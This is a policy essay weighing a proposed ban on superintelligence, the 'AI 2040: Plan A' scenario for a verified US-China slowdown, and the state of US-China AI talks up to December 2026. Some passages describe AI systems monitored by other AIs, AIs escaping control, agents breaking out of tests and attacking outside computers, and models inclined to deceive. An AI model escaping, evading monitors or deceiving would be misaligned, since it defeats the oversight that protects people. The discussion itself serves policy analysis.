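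The small number of researchers involved makes a ban on superintelligence research more plausible. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Most researchers want a legal job and a salary, so a ban on publishing and funding would probably stop most of the work. After the Cold War, an international centre paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research.

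Scher and colleagues admit that a few researchers with ordinary hardware could work on a new approach to AI unnoticed. If the approach needed little compute, the limits on chips would not stop it either. Inspectors might spot a new method when someone used it in a monitored training run, but a government could keep it secret until it was ready to break the treaty.

Interviews with researchers are a weak safeguard because the draft lets each researcher's home government oversee the interview. A Chinese researcher would be unlikely to reveal a secret state project with a Chinese official in the room. Whistleblowers who got out of the country could at least claim asylum.

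A government could also misuse these powers, since an authoritarian state would find it useful to track scientists, control what they publish and gather chips in a few places. Even in the United States, it is unsettled whether the government can constitutionally make privately discovered nuclear information secret from the start. Scher and colleagues answer that an aligned superintelligence built by a private company could leave perhaps one to ten people with unmatched power. If that happened, it would be much worse than intrusive regulation. But governments would have the new powers immediately and might keep them for decades, so the draft would need much more detail on the narrow scope and outside checks it mentions.

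### Political support

In October 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that organised the statement, also published a poll of 2,000 American adults, in which 64% said that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, or that nobody should until it was proven safe and controllable.

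This suggests that banning superintelligence is popular, at least in the United States. It is much weaker evidence of support for this treaty, since neither the statement nor the poll involved accepting Chinese inspectors in American data centres or military strikes on foreign ones.

Scher and colleagues say the political will for their treaty does not yet exist. MIRI suggests that a crisis, a near miss or growing public pressure could change this quickly, and describes gradual steps to take in the meantime. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure and start tracking their own chips. They would then warn each other of major training runs, test inspection methods together and negotiate limits.

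A gradual approach is more realistic, but it may take too long for the draft to work as written. The draft concentrates on training because, in August 2025, running existing models did not seem enough to advance superintelligence research much. A year later, AI was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development. If models already in use can do much of the forbidden research, inspectors will also have to monitor what those models are working on. Scher and colleagues expect this to be harder and more invasive than checking for new training runs.

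## A verified slowdown: AI 2040: Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario depicting the long slowdown it had been unable to fit into *AI 2027*. The group calls the scenario a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the United States and China keep AI below superintelligence for about a decade, check on each other throughout, and use the time to learn how to align it. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, ten years later than it would have without the deal.

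In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the American government makes only good decisions. Every other government behaves as the authors think it would, and tries to cheat when cheating would benefit it. The scenario therefore tests whether the deal could survive a self-interested China, but not whether the United States would propose it.

Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5–20%, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report from his late-July interview on the 80,000 Hours Podcast. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, a critique in Friedman's newsletter, gives the scenario's own range as 3–15%. According to Lawfare, Kokotajlo had already changed his estimate after publication. Even if governments adopted the plan, he would expect about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. He compares this to playing Russian roulette with everyone, but still thinks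 the alternatives are worse.

### From a deal in 2029 to a handover in 2040

In the scenario, a series of alarming new models in the late 2020s convinces the White House that it has lost control of the situation. Analysts warn that if the United States slows down alone, China will overtake it, so the president proposes joint regulation and China agrees. According to Astral Codex Ten, the authors find this plausible because Chinese leaders also think things are moving too fast and cannot rule out extinction, and because China is losing the race and would be better off with an enforced tie.

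After the deal in 2029, the two governments take joint control of new chips. They tell the few companies that design and make advanced chips to supply only licensed customers, and send inspectors to the factories. They then search for the chips already in use by locating large data centres and following sales records. AI 2040: Plan A estimates that they would find 98.5% of these chips.

The chips go to licensed data centres, called whitesites, where each country's auditors can see what the other's chips are doing. Some of the monitoring equipment does not exist yet, and Alexander expects it to take one or two years to develop. Kokotajlo puts the initial cost of the hardware at less than $10 billion. Companies stop training new models while the two sides negotiate the rules and install the equipment, which is in place in 2030.

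Each country continues to regulate its own companies. Under a rule called total research transparency, the companies publish how they train their models and what they are working on, but keep customers' conversations and the weights of their best models private. Kokotajlo wants this openness partly so that outsiders can spot dangerous research and nobody can secretly train an AI to serve one company or politician. It also lets other companies and countries catch up, which he counts as an advantage because it prevents a monopoly.

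In the early 2030s, training resumes under a capability ceiling, an agreed limit on how capable new AI systems may be. The two countries raise this ceiling together. Companies such as Anthropic and DeepSeek still build and sell models, and customers everywhere can use them. "AI 2040: Plan A" proposes that most of the improvement come from adding chips rather than from better algorithms, because governments can count chips and a hidden project cannot copy them. Other countries join as observers with little say over the rules, in exchange for data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth.

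Around the middle of the decade, the two countries stop raising the limit on AI capability, once AI is about as capable as the best human experts. Millions or billions of copies then work on alignment and most other problems. Because nobody assumes that these systems are fully trustworthy, they run in guarded data centres with connections so slow that sending out a copy of a model would take decades. AI systems from other companies and countries monitor them and report anything suspicious to people. If an AI escapes or nearly escapes, its operators prepare to bargain with it rather than treat it purely as an enemy.

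The economy still grows quickly during the slowdown, by about 85% in a year by 2032–33, and governments later agree to limit growth to one doubling a year. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have paid jobs, and everyone else lives comfortably on a dividend from the new wealth. The growth limit matters to the deal because unequal growth could restart the contest. If the two economies started at the same size, and America's grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, America's would be about nine times the size of China's after ten years. The two countries confine AI-driven industry to special zones that they can both monitor.

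Around 2040, when people are very certain that the AI systems are aligned, they give the systems what Alexander calls the sovereignty layer of government. Elected and party leaders still make ordinary policy, but an aligned AI controls the nuclear weapons and can refuse a launch order or stop a coup. Like the treaty AI in AI 2027, this arrangement would largely remove the commitment problem, but in Plan A people have had years to study the systems they are trusting.

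In the story, the AI systems begin an intelligence explosion soon after the handover. Alexander says the timing is only for narrative flow, and that if the AIs asked to wait until 2100, people should let them. If alignment is still unsolved in 2040, the plan lets the pause continue indefinitely.

Superintelligence then helps human governments decide what to do with the rest of the universe. In the epilogue, everyone gets tickets to a share of space, which they can sell, and slavery and torture are banned. Readers of the AI Futures Project's announcement worried that religious or political fanatics would get large regions, and that people might tell their AI to keep them faithful to one creed forever. One author replied that the epilogue is only a sketch of what might happen, and that people should leave most such questions to AI systems able to answer them. He agreed that making AI good enough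 at philosophy could be very difficult, and wished the team had written about this more carefully.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

Allowing more chips during a pause is risky. If the deal collapsed in 2035, the race would resume with far more compute than anyone had in 2029, and an intelligence explosion could be much faster.

*AI 2040: Plan A* proposes mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would build its own in Canada. The chips would stop working unless they regularly received a coded message from the other country. If either country found that the other had broken the deal, it could stop sending the messages and destroy the other's data centres. Each country would also store roughly the chips it had before the deal, so a breakdown would return them to about the balance of compute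 they started with.

The idea is close to MAIM, and Dan Hendrycks complained in the comments on the announcement that the scenario did not cite it. The authors apologised and promised to add a citation. MAIM depends on data centres that happen to be vulnerable. Plan A deliberately puts them where a rival can reach them, and both governments agree in advance on what would justify an attack.

If the threat works, a country that openly breaks the deal loses most of its compute and gains little, since it has already published its best algorithms. AI 2040: Plan A also argues that a secret project would be too small to succeed.

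In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson doubts that the threat would work. Compute in the scenario grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The authors estimate that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would take a year in 2030 would therefore take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Inspectors who needed a few days to detect a violation might be too late. The violator could also use banned algorithms immediately, because their inventors would have had to publish them.

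Davidson mainly worries that the injured country would not retaliate. If the United States breaks the deal, China can destroy the American data centres, but it will lose its own in return, along with the chip factories and robots that by then make up much of its economy, so it might prefer to race. The same fear of retaliation that deters nuclear attacks could stop a country from enforcing the deal.

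The balance of chips makes this worse for China. In 2040 the United States has 35% of the world's compute and China has 20%, but the United States has 80% of the chips in storage and China has only 8%. If China carried out its threat, its compute would fall from more than half of the American total to a tenth of it. The threat therefore seems least believable when the United States cheats. Davidson suggests programming reliable AI systems to bomb the data centres without human approval, but few governments would accept the risk of a false alarm.

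He is nevertheless sympathetic to Plan A. If an intelligence explosion is already 99% likely to kill everyone, making it faster changes little. The extra compute also lets companies run large models that reason in readable English instead of smaller ones whose reasoning people cannot follow. The danger he describes matters most to someone who thinks the default risk is around 10% and that a shortage of compute might otherwise have prevented an explosion.

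### How far a hidden project could get

The inspectors miss about 1.5% of existing chips. If research depended only on compute, those chips would need about 67 years (1 ÷ 0.015) to do the research the full stock does in one. "AI 2040: Plan A" estimates a much shorter time, though still more than a decade.

Better algorithms shorten the time a hidden project needs, and so does putting all its chips into one effort. Companies working openly use many of their chips to serve customers and divide the rest among competing projects. If half the world's chips serve customers and five companies share the other half equally, each company does research with 10% of the world's chips. A hidden project with 1.5% would then need only about seven years to match one year of a single company's research.

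The table combines these effects. It uses the historical pace cited by Scher and colleagues, at which the compute needed falls by two-thirds each year. The last column uses the chips that a hidden Chinese project has in one branch of the scenario, equal to about 500,000 H100s out of 200 million, or 0.25%.

| Improvement in the hidden project's algorithms | 1.5% of chips, to match a year of the full stock | 1.5% of chips, to match a year of one leading company | 0.25% of chips, to match a year of one leading company |
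|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67 years | 7 years | 40 years |
| A quarter of the historical pace | 11 years | 4 years | 9 years |
| Half the historical pace | 7 years | 3 years | 6 years |
| The full historical pace | 4 years | 2 years | 3 years |

One reader inferred from that branch that the hidden project would reach superintelligence around 2044, and asked why it would need more than ten years to do the one year of work that remained when the pause began. An author answered that the project has far less compute. Judging by the table, that answer is reasonable if algorithms improve at no more than about a quarter of their historical pace, and if the project either is as small as the authors assume or has to match much more than one company's work. If algorithms kept improving at their historical pace, a hidden project could finish well before the handover in 2040.

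The calculation is crude, since research also depends on people and on the quality of the AI doing it. A hidden project would slow down as its chips wore out, because it could not easily buy more. According to another reader, most chips fail after about five years of heavy use. A stolen model would speed the project up a great deal. In AI 2040's default trajectory, it takes only two months to get from AI that outperforms top experts to superintelligence. A project that stole such an AI and had 1.5% of the world's chips, against a leading company's 10%, would need about 13 months to reach superintelligence. The plan therefore keeps model weights secret while making almost everything else public.

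A hidden project must also avoid discovery for all those years. "AI 2040: Plan A" puts its chance of staying secret and progressing fast enough at less than 10%, and concludes that it would not be worth attempting. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that China would gain even if its project failed, because signing the deal would have slowed the United States. But China would get that benefit even if it complied, so the objection is a reason for the United States to question signing the deal rather than a reason for China to cheat.

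### What each government would give up

Friedman thinks a shared fear is not enough to make the plan a workable bargain. The plan gives China American algorithms, time to catch up and a place near the frontier. Washington would probably least like to concede these, but Beijing would see an agreement without them as containment. Better inspections cannot make the terms acceptable, because they only show whether a country is keeping them.

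NIPP (2026), a paper from an American defence policy think tank, makes the American objection more bluntly. It says China knows it is behind in the most advanced models and the hardware that runs them, so it benefits from slowing everyone else while it tries to speed up. Davidson worries that if the deal broke down, China would have the newest algorithms, and perhaps the newest chip technology, on top of its industrial strength. He thinks a decisive Chinese lead would probably produce a global dictatorship, but that Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it increases this one.

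The authors reply that the American lead is dangerous to most Americans as well. Kokotajlo argues that no president could use nuclear weapons to become dictator at home, but superintelligence would be extremely effective in domestic politics. American voters might therefore gain from a deal that reduced American power. This is a good argument for the public, but it is least likely to persuade the officials and company heads who would have to give up the power.

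Beijing might refuse too. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, puts the American lead in AI at about eight months and notes that China leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and much else. A rising country might see no need for one of the most intrusive agreements in history. The AI Futures Project replied that if China caught up, it would have less reason to want a deal but the United States would have more. That is true, but the plan needs both countries to want a deal at the same time, on terms that suit whichever is ahead.

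The Communist Party's interests may also differ from China's. Cheap AI labour could make ordinary Chinese people much richer while weakening the leaders who would have to approve the deal. A defender of the plan answered that losing the race to the United States would threaten those leaders even more. Friedman thinks the leaders might understand all this and still choose weaker AI that they controlled over stronger AI that foreigners could inspect.

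The plan also faces practical obstacles. An American president would need Congress to pass laws and fund agencies, and would probably face lawsuits from the companies. Canada, Mongolia and the countries in the chip supply chain would want something in return. Friedman notes that the project's own assessment lists much of the core work on monitoring as not started or not on track, although the scenario needs it within about three years. Semafor said the plan reads a bit like a fairy tale in which leaders suddenly put aside politics and greed. Kokotajlo told the outlet he was aiming for careful analysis rather than persuasion, and hoped others would make it more compelling.

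### Who decides what is dangerous

"AI 2040: Plan A" describes in detail how governments would monitor each other but says very little about how they would settle disagreements. In one episode, set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while people use it. Chinese regulators find this acceptable, but American regulators think it should be banned because tests done before release would no longer show what the model could do later. The US president and Xi Jinping argue, threaten each other and then agree on a ban. Under the plan, governments generally prohibit a practice when most nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", think it unsafe.

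*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that agreements normally exist to replace this kind of struggle with rules, and asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". Each government would give its main rival the power to wreck its economy without knowing how they would resolve a dispute before one of them used that power. The signs of a violation would also be unclear. Radar can detect a missile launch, but experts might disagree for weeks about whether a training run was dangerous.

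The authors debated how much structure to include and left it loose. They say they would gladly adopt a better procedure, and that even muddling through with open research would be better than the present race. Kokotajlo compares the arrangement to the alliance against Germany in the Second World War, when American and Soviet officials coordinated constantly while spying on each other. The comparison helps explain how rivals could work together without detailed rules, but the wartime allies had an enemy they could both see, and their cooperation ended soon after its defeat.

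Even with good rules, officials may explain away bad news. AI 2040's examples of failure include regulators who defer to the companies they oversee and leaders who approve a risky system because they want it to succeed. A participant in the discussion of the plan imagined how this might happen. An Indian company publishes a harmless-looking training method that makes its model seem smoother. Academics suspect that it also makes the model smarter, but standard tests don't detect any improvement. The American agency has 200 staff and many other complaints to handle. By the time it contacts India about the method, European and American companies have copied it. A month later, there are faint signs that models trained this way are more inclined to deceive people, but it is nearly impossible to get several presidents to reverse something already in use.

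Total research transparency is the best available answer to this, because an official could not keep the evidence private. Competitors, foreign governments and independent researchers would see the same results and could object. But openness would not make anyone act on the results, and the Indian method spread partly because everyone could read about it.

Open research could also help someone discover an algorithm efficient enough to escape the limits on chips. The reader who raised this risk wanted to ban researchers from publishing or sharing such ideas, and to let only people with security clearances work on them. One reply was that Washington and Beijing would both learn of any breakthrough, and each could then run it in secret. Kokotajlo added that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe, though he was open to stricter rules if governments would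 support them.

"AI 2040: Plan A" argues that publication would probably slow algorithmic research, since a company gains less from a discovery that its competitors can use immediately. However, researchers often like to publish, and an idea can be valuable to whoever uses it first. Romeo Dean, one of the authors, has conceded that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation. The hidden-project estimate depends on that slowdown succeeding.

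### Privacy, and the price of being wrong

By the 2030s, people would be using AI for most of their work and many of their private decisions. Plan A lets governments inspect much of the computing involved. It allows the equivalent of 100,000 H100s worldwide to serve customers under a guarantee that nobody keeps their data, another 100 million under a weaker guarantee, and 100 billion with no guarantee. If governments used all three allowances in full, about one-millionth of this computing power would have the strong guarantee. Either government could also abandon the privacy rules without breaking the rest of the deal, and the other would have little reason to punish it for doing so.

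The authors reply that the plan would still work with a much larger private share and without its ban on releasing the weights of new frontier models. They add that surveillance would be worse in a race, because fewer companies and countries would have advanced AI and the public would know less about it. They may be right about the race, but a plan that aims to prevent the concentration of power should probably include the much larger private share from the start.

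These costs would be hard to justify if superintelligence were far away. Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, considers this the strongest and loudest objection to the plan. Kokotajlo answers that people have repeatedly predicted that AI progress was about to stall, and that developers have overcome each supposed barrier within a couple of years. His median date for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028. If he is wrong, a ceiling that AI never reaches would hold back little technology, but the inspections, the published algorithms and the data centres in Mongolia would still be expensive.

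### Shorter and longer delays

AI 2040 also sketches alternatives in less detail, labeled with letters that follow an October 2025 scheme by co-author Ryan Greenblatt. In Plan B, there is no strong agreement with China, and the US government secures its companies a lead of one to three years to use for safety work. This is close to what Amodei now wants. It doesn't need China's consent, but it gives researchers much less time and leaves China with the same reasons to interfere. Plan C relies on a leading company using a lead of a few months for safety work, and Plan D is roughly a race in which a few concerned employees do what they can.

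Plan S is a shutdown of frontier development, like the draft ban but with less detailed terms. AI 2040 says it might be better than Plan A, but prefers Plan A mainly because it expects a shutdown to collapse, plausibly within a decade, before anyone has solved alignment. A shutdown also gives a hidden project more time to catch up with the halted industry.

Their own figures weaken this argument somewhat. Friedman reports that they give Plan A about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years, roughly as long as it has to last. If Plan A is nearly as fragile as a shutdown, what each would leave behind when it failed matters a great deal. Plan A would leave better alignment research but also much more compute, unless the two countries actually destroyed it.

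Some readers would therefore limit chips instead of algorithms. One proposal would dismantle the chip factories and their machinery, so a country that broke the agreement would first have to rebuild them. An author called this "plausibly as good or better than Plan A", but warned that 100,000 hidden chips would matter much more in a world that had scrapped the rest. Under another proposal, nicknamed Plan A*, governments would severely restrict the supply of chips while algorithms kept improving. Its proponent thinks this could often gain 15 to 30 years.

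Forethought leans toward a similar approach, at least to begin with. Governments that limit chips first can build more later, but they would find it very hard to destroy chips they had already built if inspections turned out to be too slow. The drawback is that hidden projects could copy better algorithms. Davidson hopes that companies could favour methods that work only on very large clusters. That seems uncertain, but the argument for limiting chips first is strong while nobody has tested the monitoring equipment or the threat to destroy data centres.

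### Regulating at home first

By the end of July, Kokotajlo had come to think that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese progress depends largely on copying American progress, so slowing the American companies would slow the Chinese ones too. Washington could begin by requiring companies to use, for example, 80% of their compute to serve customers and only 20% for research. It could also track chips, protect whistleblowers and hire officials who understand AI.

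This is easier to start than Plan A, because it needs no agreement on inspections or on who gets which algorithms. Friedman also recommends stronger domestic regulation, followed by narrow obligations and limited inspections that either side could reverse. But American restraint would hold China back only while China was behind. If the American lead is six to 12 months, Chinese companies could soon have little left to copy, and Washington would have about that long to get an answer from Beijing.

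## What Washington and Beijing have said and agreed

The two governments first held official talks on AI in 2024 and resumed them in 2026. They have agreed to warn each other of AI accidents and to keep talking, but not to anything that would slow AI development in either country.

### A dialogue that stopped and restarted

The first official US–China meeting on AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), published by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, describes the two delegations as mismatched. The United States sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra, then at the White House and now at Anthropic, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. The discussion drifted into politics and trade.

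That November, in Lima, President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. As MacCarthy and Schonander point out, this was not a formal agreement, and neither government made its restraint depend on the other's. A second round of talks never reached the agenda after Donald Trump returned to office, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026).

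The Brookings essay traces the revival of talks to April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found unknown flaws in software. Trump visited Beijing the following month. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), the two leaders agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", a phrase both governments have used since. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep powerful AI models away from non-state actors. On 19 May, China's Foreign Ministry confirmed that the presidents had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI.

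The scholars at Fudan observe that Bessent's emphasis on terrorists and criminals gave the two governments a shared threat to discuss and moved attention away from their military rivalry. That probably made it easier to start talking. But every proposal for a settlement concerns what the two governments themselves might do with AI.

### The September agreement

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own list of results. The Chinese list, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), puts AI seventh of eight. It says the two countries would establish a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The next exchange would be in November 2026.

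The White House's list, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), has the same two items but calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and gives the date of the next exchange as "by November 2026". The White House also announced that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout.

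The American name for the dialogue is misleading. VOV's *AI sẽ chốt ai thắng ai trong cạnh tranh chiến lược* reports that in September Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "superintelligence" in communications that have no legal force. The order covers existing AI, so the name does not commit either government to discussing AI far better than humans.

Neither list defines an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger would be an AI agent accessing websites or other online resources without permission. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson would also count deliberate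 attacks that use AI.

A working channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If American AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese data centre, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, Beijing might mistake it for sabotage and retaliate. A quick warning from Washington could help, but a government that had ordered the sabotage could send the same message. To be believed, Washington might have to hand over records of what the agents did. Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

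### November and early December

On 10 November Bessent described the dialogue in more detail in a speech in New York. He expected the two sides to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said Americans should have no illusions about the differences between the two countries. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the plan contained no commitment to slow AI development.

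Six days later, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips and servers. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* explains that Chinese organisations had been renting computing capacity in overseas data centres without buying the restricted hardware. Amodei had asked Washington to close this route. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

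Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new rules. According to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate to address AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The two leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for the overall US–China relationship.

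Bessent later told the broadcaster CNBC that the presidents had agreed, more specifically, that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions (Rediff, 2026). Xinhua reported no such commitment. The United States had not published its own account when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* appeared, so the public evidence for this agreement is mainly Bessent's interview.

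Even if Xi did agree, the two governments have not explained which military actions count as major or how involved a human must be in the decision. An officer who approves every target an AI suggests after looking at each for a few seconds is arguably involved. As TechRadar notes, the governments also have not explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

It is unclear whether the dialogue held its November session. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and the presidents' conversation may have served as the promised exchange. But neither government seems to have announced a separate meeting of officials by early December.

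The two armed forces met more often. In Washington on 2 and 3 November they discussed crisis communications, and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November they discussed unsafe encounters at sea, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). A memorandum on preventing accidents has moved slowly because American officials disagree about it. On 1 December Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, said that Washington wanted "strategic stability" and was not trying to strangle China. Trump and Xi were due to meet again within days, at the G20 summit in Miami.

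| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Warning each other of AI incidents | Agreed in September | Agreed in September |
| Further talks on AI | Agreed in September | Agreed in September |
| Exchanging methods of testing models | Bessent expects it | Not in the September list |
| Human control of nuclear weapons | Biden affirmed it in 2024 | Xi affirmed it in 2024 |
| Human involvement in other military decisions | Agreed in Shenzhen, according to Bessent | Xi called for human control of AI in general |
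| Limits on AI development | None | None |
| Inspections of data centres or chips | None | None |
| Shared control of advanced AI | None | None |

### Washington wants to stay ahead

At the Shenzhen summit, Trump opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that he objected that regulation could hamper innovation. In June, Bessent had said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead, according to Seth's *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (2026).

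Around the Beijing summit, Bessent also said that the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead", and that China was interested in guardrails for the same reason. This is the reasoning behind negotiating from a lead, though Washington has so far asked for very little in return.

US policy on chips is less consistent than US talk of leadership. Fudan University, citing Reuters, reports that the Commerce Department approved about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip but not Nvidia's best. Each could buy up to 75,000, or about 750,000 in all, which is a large number for a government that wants to limit its rival's compute. Under rules from January, however, the chips must pass through the United States for testing, and the US government takes a share of the revenue.

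These conditions increased Chinese fears that someone might tamper with the chips or install back doors. In November Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips, and guessed that China was "probably many years behind". Whatever the main reason for the weak demand, a government that distrusts ordinary chips because Americans have tested them is unlikely to accept American monitoring devices inside them for verification.

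### Beijing wants human control and equal rules

Before the Shenzhen meeting, Xi had called for AI to remain under human control when he opened the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July. The Center for American Progress suggests a self-interested motive. An AI that escaped control and caused chaos across China could threaten the Communist Party's rule, and the party probably thinks such an AI is more likely to come from a hurried American company than from a Chinese one. If so, Beijing has a reason to want American development to be safer, and perhaps slower. In his published remarks, Xi has neither asked for a slowdown nor offered one.

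Around the beginning of September, the state broadcaster CCTV published what many observers took to be China's terms for talks. The terms were that the two sides should distinguish genuine security threats from technological competition, and that the United States should prove that any rules would bind its own companies equally. CCTV named Anthropic and asked why Washington should not first investigate such companies, publish their rules and have third parties audit them.

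The Center for American Progress considers the second condition mostly met. Washington had already delayed or restricted some American models while leaving Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, outside its framework for reviewing releases. Illinois will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. The Center's view seems generous, because the federal framework is secret and CCTV was asking for public rules. A government that regulated its own companies openly could answer the complaint better, which is another argument for regulating domestically first, as Kokotajlo now recommends.

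According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators claimed in July that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the race. They also expected that more restrictions would push Chinese companies toward self-sufficiency.

The scholars at Fudan give the most detailed Chinese reply to the lead-first argument. They question how large the American lead is, citing Stanford University's AI Index, in which the top American model was only 2.7% ahead of the top Chinese one on a popular benchmark in March 2026. They also report that China leads in robotics and energy infrastructure, though American private investment in AI was about 23 times larger. They think China might be the first to use AI on a large scale even without the best model. A government that shares this view has less reason to accept terms set by the country in the lead.

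They add that China will not accept conditional permission to buy chips in place of fair market access, or build its most important computing infrastructure on supplies that another country can cut off. Chinese chips already made up more than 41% of AI accelerator shipments in China in 2025. But even if the gap between today's models is narrow, automated research could still widen it quickly, as Hendrycks and Khoja point out.

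Many Chinese specialists expect hostility between the United States and China to return once Trump leaves office, if not sooner, according to Minval Politika's summary of a *Foreign Affairs* essay. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University said after Shenzhen that summits would not change America's basic choice to compete with China. Beijing therefore wants to secure practical results that a later president might choose to keep. The expected return of hostility gives China a reason to sign agreements soon, but also a reason to doubt any American promise that has to last for decades.

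### How much to ask for

Policy researchers in Washington disagree about what the dialogue should attempt. MacCarthy and Schonander want a regular technical exchange without bargaining. Experts would compare ways of detecting and reducing a few dangers: cyberattacks, help with making weapons of mass destruction, and unreliable AI in critical infrastructure. Each country would adopt whatever it found useful, whether or not the other did the same. The agenda would exclude export controls, restrictions on open models and Chinese access to the best American models. The two sides could discuss red lines only after they had built some trust.

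This plan is realistic, and officials who know each other would be useful in an emergency. But it can only produce measures that each government would be willing to take alone. A company that fears its competitors, or a government that fears its rival, may be willing to slow down only if the other side does too, and parallel action does not help with that.

The Center for American Progress wanted the two governments to start on it. It proposed five results for the September talks:

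- An emergency channel for AI safety.
- A shared definition of a "genuine security threat" that would justify slowing development.
- A working group on pace, with a date for its next meeting.
- A joint declaration that both countries' research on aligning and controlling AI should be public.
- A statement by the two presidents on loss of control.

The September lists contain the first and a small part of the third, since the governments set a time for more talks but did not mention pace.

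An advantage of the second item is that it uses China's own condition. The two sides could begin with one clear case, such as AI agents that break out of a test and attack outside computers, and expand the definition later. The think tank suggested that American officials brief Chinese officials on the Hugging Face attack and take questions, to make the danger concrete. The fourth item might be worth doing even without Chinese cooperation, because Americans would also be safer if Chinese developers used better methods of control.

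Chris McGuire, who worked on technology at the National Security Council under Biden, has proposed a more ambitious goal than MacCarthy and Schonander. He wrote that talks should aim for agreements that would constrain China's AI development and put "modest constraints" on America's. But after the September summit, he said its limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could support, because China is behind but near enough to believe it can catch up.

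McGuire also wants tighter export controls to maximise the American lead, and thinks they need not rule out cooperation on safety. A larger lead might make limits more attractive to Beijing by persuading it that it could not win, but it would also make Beijing more afraid of what the United States might do next. The record so far doesn't show which effect would be stronger, because neither government has publicly offered the other a limit.

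### What this means for the proposals

The exchange of testing methods is a small step toward an agreement on the pace of AI development, because two governments cannot enforce a shared capability ceiling unless they agree on how to measure capability. But comparing methods is much easier than letting a rival test one's best model, and Trump currently opposes the kind of rules that a ceiling would require. Bessent's objection to a pause leaves slightly more room for an agreement. He argued that America can't pause because China won't, so a credible Chinese offer to pause would remove that argument, though he might still object for other reasons.

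A ban on superintelligence is even further from current policy. The two countries have not yet publicly agreed on when to report an accident, and a ban would require them to accept permanent inspections and give up the technology they are competing to lead.

The November events are mildly encouraging for those who would negotiate from a lead. Xi met Trump even though the new chip restrictions had come three days before the summit. Export controls and safety talks can evidently coexist, at least while the two sides ask so little of each other in the talks. There is no sign yet that China would accept an American-led order in return for a share of the benefits, and its threatened countermeasures and investment in its own chips suggest that it would rather become less dependent.

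A joint project looks the least likely, because it would require much more cooperation than sharing a model for cyber defence, and the two countries seem unable to do even that. Anthropic included organisations from 15 countries in its programme for fixing the flaws that Mythos could exploit, but none from China. Triolo calls giving Chinese institutions access to the best American models "politically radioactive".

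Both leaders' statements also conflict with settlements that end with AI in charge. In Plan A, AI eventually gets the final say over nuclear weapons, and in AI 2027, it enforces a treaty. Xi wants AI always to remain under human control, and Bessent says Trump agrees that major military actions should. Both governments might change their minds after years of good evidence about alignment.

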